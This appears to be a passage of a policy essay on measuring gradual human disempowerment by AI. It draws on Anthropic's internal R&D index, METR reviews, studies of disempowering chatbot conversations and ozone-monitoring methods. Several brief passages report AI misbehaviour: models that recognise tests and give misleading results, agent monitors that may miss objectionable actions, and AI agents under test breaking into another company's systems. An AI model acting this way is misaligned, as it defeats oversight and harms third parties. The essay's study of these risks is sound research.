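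Even a perfect test of time horizons would measure only capability. A model might be able to complete month-long tasks while companies and governments used it for nothing important. An official could also hand over decisions to a system that is not very good at making them.

### Anthropic's rating of its own research

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development is carried out by its model Claude. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that the company wants the public to see more of what happens inside AI companies.

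The index uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

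IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic produced these figures. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records of July 2026, including messages on its chat system, Slack, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI had done the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated them.

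Using a separate model for the rating does not make it independent, because two versions of Claude could share a tendency to overstate Claude's contribution, just as the two ozone instruments on NASA's satellite shared a faulty plate. The index could jump if Anthropic changes the rating model, or drift upwards if each new version gives slightly higher ratings for the same work. Nobody has shown that either has happened, but Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

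The cutoff between levels can also exaggerate change. If a quarter of the tasks moved from just below the line for AL4 to just above it, the index would rise by 25 points even though the work had hardly changed. The rise since February probably reflects a real change, but the index may make that change look more sudden than it was.

Outsiders have had limited success in checking Anthropic's figures. In May 2026, METR reviewed an earlier risk report in which the company had relied on a survey of how its staff used AI (METR, 2026). METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, how it framed its questions and their lack of detail.

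METR then examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The main result, as summarized in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration. This makes a large rise in Claude's role more believable, but it cannot confirm the 26% figure because it measures a change in speed rather than a share of the work.

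Readers can't check METR's result either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company understandably wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster, but without that evidence outsiders can't recalculate the result the way they can with the carbon dioxide data from Mauna Loa.

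Anthropic also published figures on supervision, which come closer to measuring influence. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on its main internal platform, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. A monitoring system blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people received about 50 of the most serious cases. These numbers could be low because the agents rarely do anything people would object to, or because the monitors miss many of the cases where they do.

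### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's consumer website for signs that AI harms people's judgement. They used a tool that protects users' privacy. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

Under one paper's definition, a person is disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. In the paper's example, someone has to decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might wrongly convince them that the land is only scrub, or pressure them into caring less about nature. It might also draft a public comment for them that does not express what they think.

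A single conversation rarely reveals a user's values or what they do afterwards, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. The most common severe form, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships or lifestyle. In some conversations the AI wrote complete romantic messages, which users seemed to send unchanged. A few users, including one who wrote "it wasn't me", later regretted sending them.

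Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in conversations that users had submitted as feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released new models at about that time, but the researchers do not know whether the models caused the rise. Different people might have started sending feedback, or users might have come to trust AI more.

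If the mix of people who send feedback changes gradually, the series drifts even if conversations in general stay the same. A new model could produce a sudden step, but that might be a real change in what users experience, which should stay in the record. The data do not show which of these happened. Anthropic could check by rating a random sample of all conversations by the same method every few months.

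This is the only one of the four series on what happens to people's own judgement, but it covers just a small part of human influence. It is about one person in one conversation, whereas Kulveit and colleagues write about influence over whole institutions. A worker could get excellent advice from Claude every day and still lose their job and their bargaining power. Sharma and colleagues suggest how individual judgement and institutional influence could be connected. Teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone, and if the AI distorted those teams' judgement, important work would gradually stop reflecting human values.

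### Why adoption is not the same as disempowerment

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on an internet forum, criticises many proposed indicators because they do not separate empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. Programmers who let AI write all their code may still decide what the program should do. Many people would see that as progress, since the programmers get more of what they want with less effort.

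Sharma and colleagues similarly point out that someone who has lost the skill of navigating by the stars but has a satellite navigation device is no less able to go where they choose. Kulveit and colleagues themselves list the difference between helpful AI and harmful replacement as an open research question.

Adoption figures, such as those from the Census Bureau's survey and Anthropic's index, cannot show that anyone has lost influence. They are still worth collecting because the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe requires people to hand over a great deal of work and many decisions to AI. Decades of low use would therefore be good evidence against their prediction, though high use would be much weaker evidence for it.

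The forum post proposes combining adoption figures with interviews and other social-science studies of people who use AI in a particular job. Suppose loan officers at two banks approve 98% of an AI system's recommendations. At one bank they may read each case and nearly always agree, while at the other they may have no time to read anything. The adoption figures would be the same, but a researcher who spent a week in each office could see the difference. Interviews could also show whether officers who overrule the system get into trouble.

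The post also suggests a more direct test, sending supervisors some cases they should reject and counting how many they approve. A reply warns that this would mostly catch the failures researchers expect. The test could miss a supervisor who notices a problem but says nothing for fear of liability, or an organisation that is slow to act on a correct warning.

Asking people whether they feel disempowered is simpler, but their answers may be misleading. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. People may enjoy being told what to do and regret it only when they see the results, so researchers should interview them again later.

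Interviews also wouldn't settle which kinds of influence matter or whose interests to count. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes influence as a number from 0 to 1, but notes that people have to make these value judgments first. Average influence could stay the same while a few owners of AI companies gained it and everyone else lost it.

### The public dashboard

*Tracking AI Influence* is a public website about gradual disempowerment. It collects indicators of AI's influence on the economy, culture and society, along with recent news. This makes the subject easier to follow for people who would not read working papers or government surveys.

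The dashboard tracks AI's influence, not people's. AI can gain influence without people losing any. For example, if a city council used AI to summarise thousands of letters that nobody had had time to read, both AI and the residents could gain influence over its decisions. To detect a loss of human influence, the dashboard would need indicators of whether people still get what they vote for, ask for or choose.

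Its introduction also does not explain how its authors define the indicators, check them or handle changes in method. A dashboard has the same faults as the series it collects. If one showed the Census Bureau's figures as a single line, for example, AI use by American firms would appear to have nearly doubled in November 2025.

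## How a long-term record of human influence could be built

A record of human influence would have to measure what people can still change, using the same method for decades. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts, found no such measurements when it wrote its preliminary report. It writes that human oversight "is not operationalized as a measurable requirement", meaning that nobody has turned it into something observers can count. It also finds that the evidence on AI's effects on people and society consists of snapshots and does not show how the effects add up.

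Kulveit and colleagues list many indicators but do not explain how to keep them comparable for decades. They also admit that many of the systems they want to measure have no external reference points. Atmospheric scientists know how to keep measurements comparable, and a small team could use their methods to record human influence, starting with how often a person changes the outcome of a decision.

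Some parts of such a record come from published proposals, while others adapt methods from the carbon dioxide and ozone records and are untested for human influence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that methods like time-series forecasting, or studies that follow the same subjects for years, might detect disempowerment before its worst effects. It is about military AI, and it warns that researchers first need a clear definition of disempowerment. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers one, treating power as the ability to change outcomes, regardless of how good they are.

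| Part of the design | Origin |
|---|---|
| Track who makes important decisions | Published: Kulveit and colleagues |
| Follow the same subjects for years | Published: *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* |
| Measure the ability to change outcomes | Published: *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* |
| Plant cases that reviewers should reject, and interview the reviewers | Published: *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* |
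| Count changed outcomes in a fixed panel of workplaces | Inferred from the proposals above and the station networks |
| Include workplaces with little AI | Inferred from baseline sites |
| Re-score the same reference cases every year | Inferred from reference gases |
| Run old and new methods side by side | Inferred from the move from Arosa to Davos |
| Store the raw records | Inferred from the revisions of the carbon dioxide scale |
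| Publish the share of readings set aside | Inferred from Mauna Loa and NASA's ozone software |
| Fund a second, independent team | Inferred from Scripps and NOAA |

### Choosing what to count

Suppose an AI system recommends refusing a benefit claim and an official grants it. The official has changed the outcome, and observers can count such changes from the office's files. The share of decisions "made primarily by AI", one of the indicators Kulveit and colleagues propose, would be much harder to measure, because somebody would have to judge whether the AI or a person was mainly responsible for each decision.

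Researchers have already counted such changes in courts. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, describes a study of the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that rates the risk of releasing defendants before trial. Judges who saw its recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but they would have made many of the same decisions without the tool. It hardly affected them if they would have agreed with it 65% of the time anyway, but affected them a great deal if they would have agreed only 40% of the time. In a laboratory study, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

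The observers need to know what the reviewer thought before seeing the AI system's recommendation. In a random sample of cases, the reviewer could write down a provisional decision first. The record would then hold the provisional decision, the recommendation and the final outcome.

The observers also have to divide the number of decisions people change by all decisions, including those no person reviewed. Suppose an office makes 1,000 decisions a month, and officials review 600 of them and change 60. A year later they review only 200 and change 20. They changed 10% of the reviewed cases both times, so a record of reviewed cases would show no decline. But the share of all decisions they changed has fallen from 6% to 2%. An analyst who excluded the unreviewed cases as "not applicable" would miss this loss of influence.

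### Choosing the sites

The panel might consist of ten courts, ten benefit offices, ten newsrooms and ten firms, spread over several countries. Some should use little AI and serve as baseline sites, because a change in the law or a cut in staff can alter how carefully people review decisions even where there is no AI. At those sites, the observers would count how often a supervisor changes the outcome a junior colleague proposed. The comparison is imperfect, since people may treat a colleague's proposal differently from a machine's.

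Most of these offices will probably adopt AI eventually. If they adopt it at different times, observers could compare each new adopter with the offices that have not yet done so.

Firms are harder to follow than weather stations because they merge and go bankrupt. If competition punishes firms that insist on human review, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, those firms will disappear from the panel. Replacing each with a similar firm would keep the average steady and hide the change. The observers should publish how many firms leave and why, and draw a fresh random sample every few years to compare with the fixed panel.

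### Fixing the protocol and the reference cases

The team has to define what counts as a changed outcome before it takes the first reading. In a benefit office, it could be a different decision on the claim or a difference of more than 5% in the amount. In a newsroom, dropping a story or altering a factual claim would count, but correcting the spelling would not. The team should choose the cases at random, after the decisions are final, so that reviewers do not know which ones it will examine.

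Human coders would then read the files and decide whether each one meets the definition. Their judgement may drift over the years as the team becomes more lenient or new members read the rules differently. To detect this, the coders would re-score a fixed set of old cases every year without seeing the earlier scores.

Suppose the coders mark 30% of the reference cases as changed one year and 33% the next. The files are the same, so the 3-point rise means the coders have become readier to mark a case as changed. If the figure for new cases fell from 20% to 19% over the same period, the real fall was roughly 4 points.

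Coders who see the same files every year will begin to remember them. The team could keep a larger set in reserve and use it only every few years, as NOAA does with its primary gas standards. The coders must also work without AI, because if they ask a chatbot how to score a difficult case, an update to the chatbot could shift the whole record.

Reference cases can keep the scale steady over time, but they can't show that it is accurate. NOAA uses a manometer to check its carbon dioxide scale, and there is no equivalent for human influence.

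### Changes of method, raw records and a second team

The team will eventually want to improve a definition or replace its software. When it does, it should score the same new cases by both the old and new methods for at least a year and publish the difference. The Census Bureau changed a question in its survey of firms without this overlap, so nobody knows how much of the survey's jump in November 2025 came from the new question. When an AI company updates a model that an office uses, the team should record the date but not adjust the data, because the update's effect on the office's decisions is part of what the record should measure.

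For each case, the team would store the file, the recommendation, the version of the AI system, the reviewer's decisions and the time of each decision. If someone later finds a flaw in the definition, the coders can rescore the old cases.

Some files will be unusable, perhaps because an office did not save the recommendation. Each month, the team should publish the share of files it sets aside and the reasons, and someone should be responsible for investigating when that share rises. Missing recommendations might mean only that an office has changed its software, but they might also mean that the AI system has begun to act without making recommendations.

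A second team, preferably with a funder in another country, would draw its own samples and train its own coders. Both teams would still depend on the same offices to keep their files honestly, just as Scripps and NOAA both depend on the same site at Mauna Loa. Interviews and complaints from the public would provide some evidence from outside those files.

The scoring would not be very expensive. Scoring 500 cases a month from each of the four kinds of workplace, at 20 minutes a case, would take about 670 hours a month, or roughly five full-time coders. Negotiating access to the files would probably take more effort.

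### How soon the record could show a change

Suppose that reviewers change 30% of outcomes at the start, that the monthly figure has noise of 4 percentage points, and that the correlation between successive months, φ, is 0.5. If the true figure falls by 2 points a year, the detection-time formula used for ozone gives

[(3.3 × 4 / 2) × √(1.5 / 0.5)]^(2/3) = (6.6 × 1.732)^(2/3) ≈ 5.1 years

An unknown level shift halfway through would lengthen this to about 8 years. Faster changes show up sooner:

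| Fall per year | Detection time | With an unknown shift halfway | Total fall by the detection time without a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8.1 years | 12.8 years | 8 points |
| 2 points | 5.1 years | 8.1 years | 10 points |
| 5 points | 2.8 years | 4.4 years | 14 points |
| 10 points | 1.7 years | 2.8 years | 17 points |

The last column is worrying because people lose more influence before a fast decline is detected, even though detection takes less time. At 10 points a year, reviewers would already have lost more than half of their initial 30% by then.

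The noise of 4 points is an assumption, and a careless design could easily exceed it. If reviewers change 30% of outcomes and the team scores 130 cases a month, random sampling alone produces noise of about 4 points. Differences in staff and in the kinds of cases would add to it. Scoring 500 cases a month would reduce the sampling noise to about 2 points.

AI could change greatly while the observers wait. The UN panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that continued for five years, the length would double between 8 and 15 times. The observers would then be confirming a trend that began with systems long out of use. The panel calls the general problem an evidence dilemma, because governments that wait for good evidence may get it too late to act.

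The team could shorten the wait from 5.1 years to 3.2 by using more cases and sites to halve the noise to 2 points. Governments could also agree in advance to act on weaker evidence. After 3.6 years there is an even chance of detecting a fall of 2 points a year, and a government that regarded the loss as hard to reverse might accept those odds.

An experiment would be quicker still. The team could randomly withhold the AI system's recommendation in some cases, while still recording it, and compare reviewers' decisions in the two groups. If reviewers disagree with the recommendation in 30% of cases when they can't see it and in 20% when they can, about 400 cases in each group would give a 90% chance of detecting the difference. An office could handle that many cases in a few months. The experiment would measure how much the advice affects decisions now, and the team would have to repeat it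 every year to see whether the effect is growing.

Real changes may also be sudden. An office that installs a new AI system may stop reviewing most cases that same week. The formula assumes a steady trend, but a large step is easy to see if nothing else changes at the same time. The team should therefore avoid replacing its coders or definitions in the months when an office replaces its AI.

### Where an earlier baseline could come from

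Many workplaces have already adopted AI, so a record that starts now would miss the beginning of that change. Archives could fill part of the gap. Courts have old case files and statistics on appeals, benefit offices have claims in which a supervisor reviewed a junior official's decision, and some newsrooms have successive drafts of their articles. Coders could score this material by the same protocol as new cases.

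The results would depend on what each office wrote down. A file with only the final decision can't show whether anybody changed the original recommendation. In some places, records of older pretrial tools contain both the recommendation and the judge's decision. These records show how judges treated a simple risk score, but they give no baseline for a time without algorithms.

The observers would need archives from several years, because one year might be unusual, as the early 1940s were for ozone at Arosa. Offices delete old files to save space or protect privacy, so the easiest useful step is to ask them now to keep a random sample.

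### Influence is not one well-mixed quantity

Because air mixes, measurements from one mountain in Hawaii can represent much of a hemisphere. Human influence varies too much from place to place for one site to represent it. Observers who study a court in one country learn little about a newsroom in another, and even within one office some people can gain influence while others lose it.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examines how AI assistants can reduce a bystander's influence by helping someone else. It measures influence as empowerment, which is how much a person's actions determine what happens to them next. Measures based only on which outcomes remain possible can miss this loss. For example, someone might still receive a benefit even though nothing they write in their application makes any difference. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly warns that a single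 score for human influence does not show which decisions people can still contest.

Human influence varies between workplaces and between the people in them, so the team should not publish a single index. Ozone is also unevenly distributed, and scientists dealt with this by building a monitoring network and reporting regions separately. A record of influence could likewise keep separate series for each kind of workplace and for different people within it. In a benefit office, one series would track the officials' influence, and another would track how often new evidence from a claimant changes the decision.

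The choice of workplaces would still limit the record. Forty sites cannot cover elections, friendships or the boardrooms of AI companies, so a steady result would be reassuring only about the kinds of decision the panel includes.

### People respond to being measured

Measuring ozone with a Dobson spectrophotometer doesn't change the amount of ozone, but measuring human influence could change how people work. A manager who knows that the team counts overrides might tell staff to override the AI more often, whether or not they have a reason. Reviewers may also read more carefully during a study, which would be good for the people whose cases they decide but would make the record unrepresentative of their usual work.

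Choosing cases after the decisions are final prevents reviewers from treating the sampled ones differently. The team can also refuse to publish results for named offices, and governments can avoid tying funding to the results. Planted cases are harder to manipulate if reviewers cannot tell them from real ones, but this can't be done in court because nobody should put an invented defendant before a judge. Judges would have to review closed files as an exercise, knowing it was a test.

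AI systems may behave differently when they are measured, too. The UN panel reports that leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results. The team should therefore attach a stored recommendation to each planted case instead of asking the live system for one.

These precautions would work best while little depends on the results. If a fall in the figures obliged a government to restrict AI, firms would have a strong reason to manipulate them. The precautions only partly address this problem, because scientists could check reported CFC-11 production against measurements of the air, but there is no equally good check on human influence from outside the offices.

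### The data are private

Benefit files contain medical histories, and firms regard their decision methods as trade secrets. Coders could work inside each office and take away only a few codes for each case, without names. That would protect people's privacy, but the original files would have to stay in a secure archive so that later coders could score them again.

Companies can also publish trends without releasing the underlying data. Sharma and colleagues did this with conversations that users of Claude had rated. They found that conversations where users appeared to have adopted distorted beliefs increased markedly from June 2025. Conversations with users who showed signs of moderate vulnerability reached about 4% by November 2025. But outsiders have to trust how the company chose and classified the conversations. Giving a second team the same access, under the same duty of secrecy, would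 be a better safeguard.

Refusal to take part is harder to overcome than secrecy. If participation is voluntary, firms with careful human review will be the most willing to join, and the panel will overstate human influence in the wider economy. Public offices are the best place to begin because a parliament can require them to take part. Firms that sell to the government could come next, with access to their files as a condition of the contract.

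### Overrides may fall because AI gives better advice

The number of overrides depends on how many mistakes the AI system makes as well as on how closely people check it. An office could have the same low rate for opposite reasons:

| For every 1,000 recommendations | At the start | Later, if the AI has improved | Later, if reviewers have stopped checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 20 | 100 |
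| Wrong recommendations that reviewers change | 80 | 16 | 16 |
| Override rate | 8% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Share of errors caught | 80% | 80% | 16% |

Under the definition in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, people who override less often have not lost power if they could still have changed the outcome. Planted errors test this ability directly. Officials would correct 80% of them in one office and 16% in the other, even if real errors became very rare. Observers should also follow each planted case to its end, because an official's correction has no effect if a manager or another system reverses it.

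An override rate counts good corrections and biased departures together, so a higher rate is not always better. The review *Man and machine* reports that a defendant's race, age, marital status and employment all predicted when judges would depart from an algorithm's sentencing advice, which suggests that some departures came from bias. Another study in the review found that a minority of judges did better than the algorithm.

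Planted errors work only when people agree on what an error is. A miscalculated benefit can be planted, but a "wrong" front page or a "wrong" sentence for a burglary can't. In such cases the team would have to rely on the provisional decisions and on interviews. If editors regularly abandon their first choice and can't explain why, that is evidence of lost influence, though weaker evidence than a missed error. The override rate therefore can't be the only measure, but it is still useful alongside the others.

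### Who would receive the results

Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol requires governments to review their controls at least every four years, and the Protocol's scientific panels report to those governments. AI has two international assessments, but neither is backed by a treaty.

The second International AI Safety Report was published on 3 February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. According to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the British government commissioned the report, and its secretariat is in the UK AI Security Institute. The report found that AI capabilities were still improving rapidly, that criminals were using AI in cyberattacks, and that some models could distinguish tests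 from real use. It was meant to inform a summit in India that month, but governments were not required to respond.

Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) notes that the report makes no specific policy recommendations. Its authors added an interim update in October 2025 because they thought the field was moving too fast for one report a year. In the interview, Bengio said that the use of AI to build monopolies or hold on to political power gets less attention than it deserves.

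The UN panel has a firmer legal basis. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives panel members three-year terms and asks them for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year that draws on existing research and excludes military AI. The panel presents the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of up to two days. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* says the panel will follow its preliminary report with a fuller one in 2027.

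| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | Montreal Protocol panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up by | The British government | The UN General Assembly | Governments that joined the treaty |
| Latest work | Second edition, February 2026 | Preliminary report, July 2026; brief on one incident, September 2026 | Assessments for 2026 |
| Subject | Capabilities and risks of advanced AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Ozone, the effects of its loss, and substitutes |
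| What governments must do with it | Nothing | Nothing, though they hear it at the Global Dialogue | Review their controls |

The panel's latest publication also shows that its focus is far from gradual disempowerment. The September brief examines how AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) gives the brief's definition of loss of control, a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. People could be able to stop any individual system and still lose influence, because stopping the systems that run their courts and companies would be too disruptive.

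dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that 22 countries declared on the day the brief came out that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control". The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, noted a call to explore an institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI crosses capability thresholds. Such thresholds would suit a sudden danger, but for a slow loss of human influence, governments would need to meet when a measure of that influence falls, even if no new system has crossed a threshold.

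The UN panel could receive the results of a long-term record, since its 2026 report identifies the gap that the record would fill, but it could not easily run one. Its mandate is to assess existing research, and the resolution asks the UN to support the panel from existing resources and voluntary donations. The General Assembly may also reconsider the panel's mandate as early as its 2027–28 session, and a record needs a budget that lasts much longer than that.

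Politics could also weaken the panel. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a group of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies lose their authority unless they balance scientific independence with the trust of governments. The Trump administration has objected to how the UN chose the panel's members. "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies," an American representative said, according to the Inquirer. The United States has most of the leading AI companies, so a worldwide duty to respond looks unlikely for now.

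Governments could agree to measure before they agree on limits, as they did for ozone in the Vienna Convention of 1985. A parliament could also act alone, by requiring its courts and benefit offices to join the panel and having the observers report to it every year. It could require ministers to respond publicly within six months if reviewers catch fewer planted errors than before, and to give their reasons if they decide to do nothing.
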